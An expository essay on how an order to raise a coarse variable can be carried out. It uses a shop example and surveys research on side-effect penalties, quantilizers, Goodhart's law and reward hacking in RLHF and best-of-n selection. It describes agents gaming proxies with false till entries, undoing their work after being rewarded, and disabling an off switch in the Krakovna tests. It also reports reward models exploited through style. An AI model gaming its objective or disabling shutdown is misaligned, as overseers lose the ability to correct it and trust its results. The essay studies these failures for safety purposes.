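The same problem can reverse the sign of the conditional rule's answer. In the earlier shop where customers buy one product in place of the other, the rule gives −2 per extra unit. The shop has no confounding, and this forecast is correct if staff reproduce the usual mixes. But it would be a mistake to conclude from it that selling more loses money.

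Averaging the parts' effects removes such results but requires a choice of weights. In the shop, this means choosing product 1's share of each extra unit, which the manager did not specify. The weights also require records of the parts. Without these, the study recommends targets other than the effect of one more unit. For example, one can compare children who do some activities with children who do none, since a total of zero has only one realization. This comparison counts the activities in the proportions in which children do them, so it again gives the conditional rule's answer.

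### The same rules in two shops

The table compares the rules in the original shop and in the branch where the variances are the other way round.

| Rule | Original shop | Branch | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 2.8 | 9.2 | Totals and revenue |
| Minimal change, observed variances | 2.8 | 9.2 | Totals and revenue |
| Minimal change, equal weights | 6 | 6 | Prices |
| Agreement | No definite effect | No definite effect | Evidence that the prices differ |
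| Range if staff can only add sales | 2 to 10 | 2 to 10 | Highest and lowest price |

Data on totals and revenue can only give answers that vary from shop to shop, so finding an answer that holds across shops requires the prices. When the parts of a total have different effects, data on the total depend on the mix of parts, and no calculation on those data alone can remove that dependence.

Minimal change with equal weights does well here because the shop is linear, so ten extra units have the same effect whatever the staff sold last week. In the cholesterol example, the effect depends on each patient's starting HDL and LDL, so we would need to know those levels as well as a measure of distance. The average effect would also change in a population with different starting levels. An instrument can also give a minimal-change answer without the prices. For example, the voucher that promotes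 both products gives 6, the answer for equal weights. But we have to know how an instrument moves each part to know which measure of distance it matches.

Tsao and colleagues mention another option, which is to change how the total adds up its parts until the agreement rule holds. In the shop this only gives revenue under another name, but it can be more informative when the parts are the values of one quantity at different times. Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018), in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, study two quantities that change together as follows:

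Xₜ₊₁ = aXₜ + noise

Yₜ₊₁ = bXₜ + cYₜ + noise

Let X be a shop's weekly advertising and Y its number of regular customers, both measured from their averages, with a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 0.5. In the records, a week with one more unit of advertising has ab/(1 − ac), or about 0.67, more regulars. If the shop permanently raises advertising by one unit, it eventually has b/(1 − c) = 2 more. Nothing confounds X and Y. The figures differ because "advertising is one unit higher" leaves the duration unspecified. In the records, a week of heavy advertising typically follows weeks with less, while the permanent increase applies to every week.

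Janzing and colleagues solve this by replacing the current level of X with a weighted sum of its past values. Here each week should count half as much as the week after it, because half of the regulars' deviation from average carries over from one week to the next. Any two advertising histories with the same weighted sum then have the same effect on the number of regulars, so the effect estimated from the records matches the effect of an intervention. The estimate also holds for a shop with a different advertising schedule, as long as b and c are the same there. But the analyst needs weekly advertising figures to calculate the sum, not just a yearly total.

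## An agent told to increase X: what each rule predicts and permits

A manager can use an estimate of what an extra unit brings in to decide whether to ask for more sales. Once she asks, an agent, which may be an employee, a contractor or a computer program, has to choose how to get them. A default realization rule can be used either to predict what will follow if total sales rise or to restrict how the agent may raise them. A rule used only for prediction doesn't restrict the agent, just as an estimate of driving time that assumes the motorway doesn't stop the driver from taking the coast road.

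The formula for do(X = x) in the first section gives the effect of the order if the agent picks micro-states with the probabilities in q, but it doesn't make the agent pick them that way. Zhu and colleagues treat the step from a high-level intervention to low-level action as a separate challenge, for example when someone who wants to boost GDP has to decide how. Pearl sees a similar gap in instructions containing "or". Imaging assumes that the agent follows a particular policy, which he says "may or may not be compatible with the intent of the action".

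### Ten more units

Suppose last week was an average week, in which the shop sold 10 units of product 1 at a price of 10 and 30 units of product 2 at a price of 2. The manager wants more revenue. She can order the agent to sell ten more units next week, or rent out the shop window for 25 and leave sales as they are. In her records, revenue is 2.8 higher for each extra unit sold, so she expects the order to raise revenue by 28 and gives it.

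The agent knows only that total sales must rise by ten. Product 1 is bulky, and a shelf that holds five units of it can hold fifteen of product 2. Both products are selling out, so the agent switches one shelf from product 1 to product 2. Sales rise by ten but revenue falls by 20, which leaves the manager 45 worse off than if she had rented out the window. The agent meant no harm and did what she asked. She had used the conditional rule to make her forecast, but no rule restricted how the agent could raise sales.

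| Rule | Change in revenue it predicts | What it lets the agent do |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | +28 on average | Draw a mix from past weeks with the new total |
| Minimal change, equal weights | +60 | Sell five more of each product |
| Agreement | No single figure; +20 to +100 if the agent can only add sales | Ask which product, or decline |
| None | No prediction | Use any mix with the new total, including one that brings in 20 less |

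If the forecast assumes f more units of product 1 and the agent sells a more, the forecast is too high by 8(f − a). For the shelf swap, the error is 48 under the conditional rule and 80 under minimal change with equal weights. More years of sales records wouldn't reduce it, because it comes from a choice the agent hasn't yet made. The range from the agreement rule would have given the manager some warning, since its lower end of 20 is less than the rent for the window. But that range also assumes that the agent can't replace product 1 entirely. If it can, revenue can fall by 60.

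Even if the agent is restricted, a manager who forecasts with a different rule can make a bad decision. At the branch in the other town, where sales of product 1 vary more, the conditional rule predicts 92 for ten extra units. An agent that sells five more of each product brings in only 60, so the manager would regret turning down 70 for the window.

The mismatch can also occur within a single agent. Suppose a program learns from the records that each extra unit brings in 2.8, then looks for the easiest way to sell more units. It finds the shelf swap and forecasts that the swap will bring in 28. The program has correctly learned how revenue changed when sales rose in the usual ways, but it applies that estimate to a method nobody had tried.

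Ordering more revenue instead of more units would prevent the shelf swap, but revenue is a coarse variable too. The agent could raise it by selling both products below cost, and the manager would then wish she had asked for profit. Often she also can't measure what she ultimately wants, such as a good reputation for the shop, soon enough to give orders about it.

She might also object that swapping one product for another doesn't count as selling more. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) discusses a similar difficulty. The hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else always add up to 24, so it is unclear whether someone who exercises more and works less has intervened on exercise. Janzing and Garrido Mejia find it unsatisfactory to settle this by asking what the person intended, because people don't always understand their own motives. The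 agent's motives wouldn't help the manager much either, since the shelf swap costs her 20 whether the agent wanted to raise the total or to get rid of product 1. With a rule about realizations, she can judge the change itself.

### Raising X as it usually rises

An agent that follows the conditional rule draws next week's mix from past weeks with the new total. When the total is ten above average, sales of product 1 exceed their overall average by a mean of one unit, with a standard deviation of about 0.95. Revenue therefore rises by between 13 and 43 in about 95% of such weeks. The shelf swap lowers sales of product 1 by five, which is more than six standard deviations below that mean, so the agent will practically never choose it.

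The main advantage for the manager is that her old forecasts still work. She can therefore supervise the agent using only the unit and revenue figures, without understanding how it works.

But the restriction excludes good methods as well as bad ones. Selling ten more units of product 1 would bring in 100, but the rule excludes this mix because it is more than nine standard deviations from the average. The rule also excludes a third product or a delivery service, however much it would earn, because no past week includes one. A shop that always followed the rule would never find out whether a new method was better.

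The usual way for a variable to rise may be harmful. Suppose a hospital ward's discharges usually rise because doctors send people home too early when beds run short. An agent that must increase discharges in the usual way will also send people home too early.

The agent also has to draw the mix at random. If the manager only says "use a mix that has occurred before", the agent can look through the records for the week that suits it best, which may be the worst week for her. With normal distributions, the rule doesn't exclude any mix, because every mix has some probability. Letting the agent redraw whenever it dislikes the result also lets it choose the mix that suits it.

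### Changing as little as possible

Under minimal change with equal weights, the agent sells five more units of each product. The squared changes add up to 50, compared with 250 for the shelf swap. The rule doesn't depend on how sales usually rise, so it can permit a mix that the shop has never sold before.

Choosing the smallest change can't always prevent side effects. If a person asks for one more hour of exercise a day, that hour has to come from something else. With equal weights, the smallest change takes 20 minutes each from work, sleep and everything else. She may not want to lose sleep, but the rule will protect it only if the measure of change gives sleep more weight.

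The more serious problem concerns the gauge that reports X. Janzing and Garrido Mejia point out that "the temperature outside" can mean the temperature of the air around a sensor or the average temperature of the region. The two are nearly the same when people only observe them, but an intervention can make them differ. Warming the litre of air around the sensor barely affects tomorrow's weather, while warming the whole region affects it a lot. They use the example to show that intervening on "the temperature" is ill-defined. It also suggests that a minimal-change agent told to raise the reading might warm only the litre of air, since that changes much less than warming the region.

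The formula for the smallest change to a sum shows when this happens in the shop. Suppose the manager sees only the total reported by the till, which is

X₁ + X₂ + G

where G is the number of units the till reports but nobody has bought. Normally G is zero. If the order is to raise the reported total by ten, and the measure gives all three parts equal weight, each part rises by 3⅓. A third of the new sales are then false, and revenue rises by 40. If a false entry counts only a hundredth as much as a real sale, 9.8 of the ten units are false and revenue rises by about 1.2.

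Weighting by observed variance works better here. It gives each part a share of the increase in proportion to its variance. If the till has never made a mistake, G has no variance and the whole increase comes from real sales. The conditional rule gives the same protection, because the past data contain no false entries. If the till does make mistakes, with a variance of 1, then false entries are a normal way for the reported total to rise, and one unit in eleven of the increase is false.

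The manager can specify actual sales, so that false entries don't count. This makes the order correct, but she still can't tell from the till alone whether the agent obeyed it.

### Penalties for side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents with numerical rewards, have developed methods that resemble the minimal-change rule. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

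total reward = task reward − β · d(s, s′)

Here s is the state that results from the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the size of the penalty. An agent crossing a room can avoid a vase by walking slightly further, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the few seconds saved by walking into it, while the penalty for breaking the eggs is smaller than the reward for the omelette.

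*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) connects its version of the penalty to earlier work on minimizing change to the environment. Krakovna and colleagues relate side effects to the frame problem, the problem of describing what an action leaves unchanged. That problem also motivated the formal languages for actions in the coin and chessboard examples. Neither paper discusses setting a coarse variable or choosing the closest possible world, so the comparison with the minimal-change rule is an inference from their similar structure.

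In the shop example, the penalty divides the increase between the two products as the minimal-change rule does, but the size of the increase depends on the penalty's weight, β. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each extra unit sold and a penalty of β times the sum of the squared changes in the two products' sales. It does best by selling 1/(2β) more units of each product. When β is 0.1, this gives five more of each, the same as the minimal-change rule for ten extra units. The increase is half a unit of each when β is 1 and fifty units of each when β is 0.01.

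Krakovna and colleagues chose β by trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 in each test environment and keeping the one that performed best by the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't observe. This is a fair way to compare penalties, but a manager who could score every outcome like that would have little need for a penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) also notes the lack of a principled way to set the weight in Turner and colleagues' penalty, and proposes adjusting it as failures occur.

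The baseline raises a question that "change as little as possible" leaves open, namely what the agent should compare the result with.

| Baseline | The agent compares the result with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state at the beginning | The agent may prevent changes that would have happened anyway |
| Inaction | What would have happened if it had never acted | The agent may undo its work after collecting the reward |
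| Stepwise inaction | What would have happened without its latest action | The comparison can miss delayed effects |

Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in small simulated grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal without touching the sushi. With the starting-state baseline, some penalties led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have been an irreversible change. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. With the inaction baseline, several penalties led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. No penalty with the stepwise baseline caused either problem.

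The shop's agent could make both mistakes. Suppose customers will buy eight more units of product 2 next week anyway because of hot weather. If the agent measures change from last week with equal weights, it still has to sell exactly five more of each product, so it must refuse three sales of product 2. If it measures change from what would have happened without it, it only has to make two extra sales, one of each product. But if it earns its reward on Monday for ten extra sales and still faces a penalty on Tuesday for the difference from inaction, it has a reason to persuade the customers to return what they bought.

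Comparing one action at a time removes that reason, because each change counts only once. The comparison must then include later effects, since a vase that the agent has just put on a belt is still intact and may break only later. Krakovna and colleagues project what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, both with and without its latest action. Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash, so spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty when compared with the crash.

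The other choice is the measure of distance. A simple measure is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. But once the agent has made this impossible, further damage adds nothing to the penalty, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose *relative reachability*, which compares everything the agent could reach from the two states:

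d(s, s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′, z) − R(s, z), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states z. R(s, z) measures how easily the agent can get from s to z, from 0 if it can't get there to 1 if it is already there. In a test where the shortest path pushed a box permanently into a corner, this measure, unlike the simple one, led the agent to take a slightly longer path that kept the box movable.

Turner and colleagues' method, *attainable utility preservation*, adds up the absolute changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals, each represented by an auxiliary reward function. They generated these functions at random and found that as few as five could be enough to prevent side effects in their tests. They explain this by saying that many goals depend on the same things. Breaking factory equipment, for example, makes it harder to produce every item that requires it. The result partly answers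 the complaint that a minimal-change rule depends on an arbitrary measure, because the designer doesn't have to know in advance which goals matter. However, the tests used very small environments, and the designer still had to decide how to describe the environments' states.

Their penalty also applies when the agent becomes more able to pursue a goal. This matters when an agent expects people to turn it off. By hiding or disabling the off switch, the agent can achieve more than if they had turned it off, so a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage it. In a test with the inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalized for any change left it working. They add that penalizing gains can also get in the way of desirable changes.

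These penalties might not stop the agent in the shop. The version of relative reachability that ignores how long it takes to reach a state penalizes only changes the agent can't undo. The agent can refill the shelf with product 1 next week and delete a false entry from the till, so emptying the shelf and making the false entry might both carry little or no penalty.

This is less of a failure than it seems, because Turner and colleagues mainly want to protect the designer's ability to correct a bad instruction. The manager loses 20 in revenue in the first week, notices and changes the order, and the shop can go back to its old mix. With a false entry, she may not notice, and a change that is easy to undo could last for years.

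### Acting only when the means don't matter

An agent that follows the agreement rule carries out an order only if how it does so makes no difference to the manager. Since the prices differ, the shop's agent asks which product she means, or declines if it can't reach her.

To apply the rule, the agent has to know which effects she cares about. Suppose a supplier pays the shop a bonus of 50 for selling ten more units of any kind. If the agent thinks she wants only the bonus, all realizations look equally good, so it may choose the shelf swap, which loses her 20 of the 50. If it thinks she cares about every detail, including which customers buy and which shelves empty first, no two realizations are the same and it will never stop asking.

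One way to limit the questions is to say in advance what the agent may change. Krakovna and colleagues describe a proposal by Zhang and others in which the agent may alter some features of its environment and has a criterion for when to ask its supervisor about altering others. Suppose the manager lets the agent change sales of product 2 but requires it to ask before changing sales of product 1. It can no longer swap the shelf without her permission. But it can sell ten more units of product 2 without asking, which brings in only 20 and is worse than renting out the window. The rule gives the agent no reason to ask whether another method would serve her better.

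Krakovna and colleagues also mention *inverse reward design*, in which the agent considers all the goals that fit its instructions in the situations it trained on. If units and revenue rose together in the training weeks, an instruction to raise units could have come from a manager who wanted either. The shelf swap raises units but lowers revenue, so an agent trying to satisfy both goals would avoid it. This method looks for an action that is acceptable under several goals, much as the agreement rule requires a result to hold across several ways of changing X. The comparison is an inference, since Krakovna and colleagues discuss the method only as a way to handle uncertainty about the objective. They warn that it fails if the stated goal was already wrong in training. For example, if the training weeks included shelf swaps and the manager praised the agent for them, the agent would have no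 reason to suspect that she wanted revenue.

Declining isn't always safe either. The driver on the winding road can't stop steering while she waits for an answer, and a shop's fresh food may spoil while the agent waits for one. An agent that is allowed to decline therefore needs instructions for what to do in the meantime, and these can be ambiguous too.

### Who chooses the realization

Researchers in automated planning have long dealt with instructions that leave out details. Wolfe's *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* gives the example of earning a PhD, which may take millions of actions as small as reading a word or striking a key. Nobody can plan at that level, so a planner works with larger actions, such as "give a conference talk", and fills in the details later. It needs a way to tell whether a plan made of these larger actions will work.

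Whether an action achieves a goal can depend on who chooses how it is carried out. Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, distinguish two readings. In the *angelic* reading, which they take from earlier work by Marthi, Russell and Wolfe, the agent can choose, so the action achieves the goal if at least one of its realizations does. In the *demonic* reading, the environment chooses, so the action achieves the goal only if all of its realizations do.

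The demonic reading can make an easy task look impossible. Srivastava and colleagues describe a robot that can place a block from the left or the right, and its gripper ends up on the side it approaches from. In a simplified model that leaves out the direction, the gripper may end up on either side. On the demonic reading, no plan can then guarantee that it ends up on the left, even though the robot only has to approach from the left. In another example, a robot emptying a dishwasher has a model that leaves out the exact path of its arm. If it has to plan for every possible outcome, it must prepare for broken dishes all over the kitchen whenever it moves.

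The table applies both readings to an agent that is told to sell ten more units and can only add sales. Revenue can then rise by anywhere from 20 to 100.

| Goal | Angelic: can the agent achieve it? | Demonic: will it happen whatever mix the agent sells? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 more revenue | Yes | Yes |
| At least 50 more revenue | Yes | No |
| At least 150 more revenue | No | No |

The readings agree on the first and last goals, the same goals for which the agreement rule gives a definite answer. This match holds whenever each realization either achieves the goal or doesn't. If at least one realization achieves the goal and at least one fails, the angelic answer is yes, the demonic answer is no, and the agreement rule gives no answer.

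In the planning research, the same agent usually makes the plan and fills in the details, so it has good reason to choose details that make the plan succeed. In the shop, the manager wants revenue, but the agent may want something else. Srivastava and colleagues don't discuss this case, but their distinction helps explain what went wrong. An agent that wants revenue will sell ten more units of product 1, while one that wants to meet the target with little effort will swap the shelf, and each is choosing the best realization for its own goal. Permitting the agent to choose the best realization therefore restricts it very little, and helps the manager only if the agent's idea of "best" is close to hers.

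If the manager doesn't know what the agent wants, she can use the demonic reading when she writes the order, giving only orders she would be happy with however the agent carries them out. "Sell ten more units" fails this test, since revenue may fall by 60. "Sell ten more units of product 1 and no fewer of product 2" passes if prices stay the same, because revenue then rises by at least 100. The agent may do whatever the order allows, so the manager has to exclude bad realizations when she writes it. She can exclude only the ones she thinks of, and in this order she forgot to require that prices stay the same.

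Many orders need both readings because the agent controls only part of what happens. Srivastava and colleagues combine them by letting the agent choose the details it controls and requiring the plan to work for every outcome it doesn't control. Suppose the agent can advertise either product, and each campaign will sell ten more units. If it advertises product 1, between six and ten of the units will be product 1, depending on the customers. If it advertises product 2, at most two will be. The first campaign brings in between 68 and 100, and the second between 20 and 36. A manager who needs 50 can therefore be sure of getting it if the agent advertises product 1. A fully demonic reading would wrongly rule this out because it would treat the choice of campaign as outside the agent's control too. Under a fully angelic reading, the agent could promise her 100, which it can't guarantee.

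Working out the effects of every possible choice can take too long. A robot that places objects on a crowded table would have to calculate which objects block which others for every position and angle. Srivastava and colleagues suggest describing such effects as definite but not yet determined, so that specialized software can work them out once it has a particular plan to check. In the shop, the description of "sell ten more units" would give the change in total sales and mark the change in revenue as undetermined. The agent would have to choose a mix and look up the prices before it could tell the manager how much revenue the order would bring in.

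## What happens when the agent pushes X to extreme values

An agent told to sell ten more units can stop once it has sold them, but an agent told to sell as many as it can has no stopping point. A method that works for the first ten extra units may be useless for the next thousand.

To see what each rule predicts as X keeps rising, we can split X into two parts:

X = V + E

Here V is what the manager cares about, and E is everything else that raises X. In the shop, X could be the extra sales that the till records after a promotion. V is then the sales that last, and E is the false entries and the purchases that customers later return. We measure each from its average, so an ordinary promotion has V = 0 and E = 0.

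Suppose V and E are independent and normal, with equal variance. Nothing then distinguishes them except their names, so on average each supplies half of any total. Under the conditional rule, the expected value of V after setting X to x is

E[V | X = x] = x/2

(The E before the brackets means "expected value".) If the variances differ, V's expected share of x is its share of the total variance, as it was for the two products. Either way, an extra unit of X raises expected V by as much at x = 100 as at x = 1. Choosing promotions by X wastes some effort on E, but the promotion with the highest X still has the highest expected V.

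Thomas and Kwa (2023) think this picture is too optimistic. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* is about Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They find that the damage depends on how often E takes extreme values.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are an example. In the table, V is normal with variance 1. The last column uses a heavy-tailed error, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. It looks like a bell curve, but its tail shrinks only as a power of x. Its variance is 3, so the table also includes a normal error with that variance.

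| x | Expected V, normal error with variance 1 | Expected V, normal error with variance 3 | Expected V, heavy-tailed error with variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, V rises until x is a little above 3 and then falls back towards its average of zero. A manager who had tried only modest promotions would have no warning of the fall. Up to x = 3, the heavy-tailed error gives better results than a normal error with the same variance.

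V falls because a very high X is nearly always due to the heavy-tailed error E, so V is about what it would have been anyway. For example, a total of 10 could be five from each part, or ten from one and nothing from the other. If both parts are normal with variance 1, five from each is about 70 billion times as likely, because a normal variable almost never reaches ten. With the heavy-tailed error, ten from E and nothing from V is about 20,000 times as likely as five from each.

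Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version for an agent that accepts anything with X above a threshold t. V and E must be independent, and V must have a finite average. E must be *subexponential*, which roughly means that when the sum of two independent copies is very large, one of them is responsible for nearly all of it. Finally, V's tail must be lighter than E's by more than a linear factor:

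tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(E > t) → 0 for some p > 1

Then E[V | X ≥ t] approaches E[V] as t rises, so in the limit choosing by X does no better than choosing at random. This is called *catastrophic Goodhart*.

The proof divides the possible values of V into four regions. Very negative values are too rare to matter. Near its average, V keeps its usual distribution, because E's tail is so flat that a slightly higher V hardly improves the chance of passing the threshold. Moderately large values of V also need a moderately large E to pass the threshold, and that combination is less likely than one enormous E. Values of V near the threshold are also too rare to matter.

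They also prove that the expected V does grow without limit as the threshold rises if V has no upper limit and E's tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does. The case where V and E have the same heavy-tailed distribution is in between. The expected V is still x/2 by symmetry, but at high x almost all of the total comes from one variable, which is equally likely to be V or E.

### Drawing from the best past promotions

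The conditional rule needs a value of x and is silent beyond the highest one on record. An agent told to raise X could instead draw at random from all past promotions with X at or above a threshold. If q is the fraction of promotions that reach it, the realization distribution is

P(m | X ≥ t) = P(m)/q if promotion m reaches the threshold, and 0 otherwise

This is what Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls a *quantilizer*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer takes a distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to perform each one, ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction. Here the distribution comes from the records and the ranking from X.

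A quantilizer limits the harm from anything that X leaves out. Suppose promotion m has a hidden cost c(m), which can be zero but not negative. Then

expected cost = Σ P(m) · c(m)/q, summed over promotions that reach the threshold

≤ (1/q) · Σ P(m) · c(m), summed over all promotions

The second sum contains every term of the first, plus others that can't be negative. So the expected cost is at most 1/q times the ordinary expected cost, whether or not the agent knows what the costs are.

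The guarantee weakens as q shrinks. Suppose one promotion in a thousand leads to a lawsuit that costs 50,000, so the expected cost of an ordinary promotion is 50. In the worst case, the promotions that lead to lawsuits are the ones with the highest X. The expected cost is then 500 for an agent that draws from the top tenth and 5,000 for one that draws from the top hundredth, while an agent that draws from the top thousandth is certain to be sued and lose 50,000.

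The next table adds what the agent gets in return. V is again normal with variance 1, and both errors have variance 3.

| Fraction kept | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, heavy-tailed error | Limit on expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.88 | 0.92 | 10 times ordinary |
| Top 1% | 1.33 | 0.64 | 100 times ordinary |
| Top 0.1% | 1.68 | 0.29 | 1,000 times ordinary |

With a normal error, the manager can get more V by accepting a weaker guarantee. With the heavy-tailed error, going from the top 10% to the top 0.1% loses two-thirds of the gain and makes the guarantee a hundred times weaker.

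According to MIRI, no other strategy with the same limit on costs does better by the agent's own score. The limit must hold for every possible cost, including one that falls entirely on a single promotion, so no promotion can have more than 1/q times its usual probability. The agent therefore does best by giving the highest-scoring promotions that maximum probability.

The guarantee depends on ordinary actions having a low expected cost. *when to use quantilization* justifies this assumption by supposing that people may forget to penalize some failures, but not the ones they often commit themselves. If the shop's staff often make false entries, the records contain them, and selecting for high X will tend to pick them. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

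They also do badly when they act repeatedly. Suppose staff resign if they have to handle two top-tenth promotions in a row. If promotions vary independently, this happens in one pair in a hundred. An agent that always picks from the top tenth makes it happen in every pair, so resignations are a hundred times as likely as usual instead of ten. The limit of ten still applies if the agent picks from the top tenth of pairs, but then it has to plan both promotions together.

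*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that quantilizing may offer little advantage over drawing from the base distribution, because whatever makes the quantilizer more powerful also makes it more dangerous. This is true of the upper limit on cost, which rises in proportion as the selection tightens. But the actual cost needn't rise that fast. If the lawsuits were independent of X, the expected cost would stay at 50 at every threshold.

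### Limiting the average departure from normal

Developers of language models often use a looser limit. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Training then pushes the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. The score is X, the reply's real quality is V, and the reward model's error is E. To stop the language model from chasing errors, developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from the base model it started as. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

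D(P ‖ P₀) = Σ P(m) · log(P(m)/P₀(m))

where P₀ is the base model's distribution over replies and P is the new one.

For a quantilizer, the ratio P/P₀ is 1/q for every outcome it keeps, so its KL divergence is log(1/q), or about 4.6 for the top 1%. But a quantilizer limits the ratio for each outcome, while a KL penalty limits only the average of the ratio's logarithm, so a few outcomes can still become vastly more common.

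Kwa and colleagues prove that if X is heavy-tailed, its average can rise by any amount with almost no divergence. For example, with the error from the tables, errors above 1,000 occur about once in 900 million draws. An agent that makes them occur once in 200 draws raises the average X by about 7.5 with a divergence of only 0.07, because it behaves as before the other 199 times. If it instead makes errors above a million occur once in 200,000 draws, the average rises by the same 7.5 with a divergence of about 0.0001. V doesn't change in either case. By contrast, a quantilizer with a divergence of 0.07 keeps the top 93% of draws and makes no outcome more than about 7% likelier than before.

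*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limits on the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case, do control how far heavy-tailed rewards can inflate. Higher orders of this divergence give more weight to large probability ratios. At infinite order, only the largest ratio counts, and a quantilizer caps that ratio. In the paper's experiments, higher-order penalties kept the proxy reward closer to the true one than a KL penalty did.

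Reward models may not have heavy-tailed errors in practice. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts written by a language model and found roughly normal rewards, though one reward model gave ambiguous results on random text. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of 13.35. They conclude that the rewards, and probably the errors, are light-tailed, but they couldn't search every possible text.

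### When E depends on V

In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As a language model optimized against the smaller ones moved away from its base model, the large model's reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, then levelled off or fell. More optimization would have kept improving V if the errors had been light-tailed and independent of V. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors weren't independent of V.

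A reader's review published with Thomas and Kwa's post objects to the independence assumption for the same reason. Smiling faces are normally evidence of happy people, but they wouldn't be in a world full of artificial faces. An expert who normally judges proposals well may judge badly when a proposal is designed to manipulate her. Thomas and Kwa also say that independence fails in real life.

Suppose the till reports V exactly for good promotions (V = 1) and ordinary ones (V = 0), but for bad ones (V = −1) it reports V plus a normal error that averages zero. The till is then right on average for every kind of promotion, and its errors are light-tailed. But every reported figure above 1 comes from a bad promotion, so selecting for high X gives a worse result than choosing at random.

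Kwa and colleagues give a milder example, in which V is standard normal and the error has variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. As the threshold rises, the expected V approaches 1, not 0 as they state, because cases with V near 1 need less error to pass, and this advantage grows with the threshold. Their point still holds, since the expected V stops improving instead of growing without limit.

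Dependence between the goal and the error can also reverse the usual advice that lighter-tailed errors are safer. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) studies a goal that can't be negative and an error that tends to be large only when the goal is small. As the agent selects harder, the expected goal falls towards zero. Among the power-law errors in this example, it falls faster when the tails are lighter.

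Better data can delay the damage. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much divergence the preference data can support. They assume that the true rewards of possible replies are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. If K is the permitted divergence, M the number of comparisons people have made, and p the fraction of replies relevant to a given prompt, the expected gain in true reward is at most

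σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Raising the divergence K helps until K reaches the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, pM. After that, the data can't support any further gain, and more divergence risks over-optimization. Because the maximum gain depends on this logarithm, going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, where a large model again stood in for people, Aouad and colleagues found that a formula of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in performance.

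*Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports a more extreme failure in reward models that grade the steps of a solution. During training against one of them, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 while the share of correct answers stayed near zero. With another, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within the first 100 steps of training, and accuracy fell to 0%. In one experiment, training raised the reward from 0.246 to 0.641, but rephrasing the solutions without changing their reasoning lowered it to 0.472. So over 40% of the gain came from style, which is clearly part of E. The rest of the gain survived rephrasing but isn't necessarily V, since reasoning can score well and still be wrong.

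A KL penalty doesn't correct any of these errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a faulty reward without repairing it. The paper also notes that some recent large-scale training has dropped the penalty, on the grounds that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better.

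Selection can also happen without training. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes n replies and the user gets the one with the highest score. No reply becomes more than n times as likely as it was without selection, so best-of-100 has the same limit on expected harm as drawing from the top 1%. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, so if it rises and then starts to fall, a larger n won't bring it back up.

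Finding the turning point requires knowing V for at least some cases. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses cases with known outcomes to estimate how true quality varies with the rank of the score, then sets a limit on n. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) avoids the work of collecting known outcomes by adjusting the selection to the shape of the score's tail. However, we can't tell from the shape of X's tail whether V or E produced it.

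### Minimal change and agreement at high X

Under the minimal-change rule, "increase X" means making only the smallest increase, so an agent pushes X to extremes only if it is rewarded for each further unit. If distance is the sum of squared changes with equal weights, half of every increase comes from V, however heavy E's tail is. If each unit of change instead adds a fixed amount of distance, the agent changes only the variable that adds less distance per unit. V therefore never changes if false entries add less distance per unit than lasting sales.

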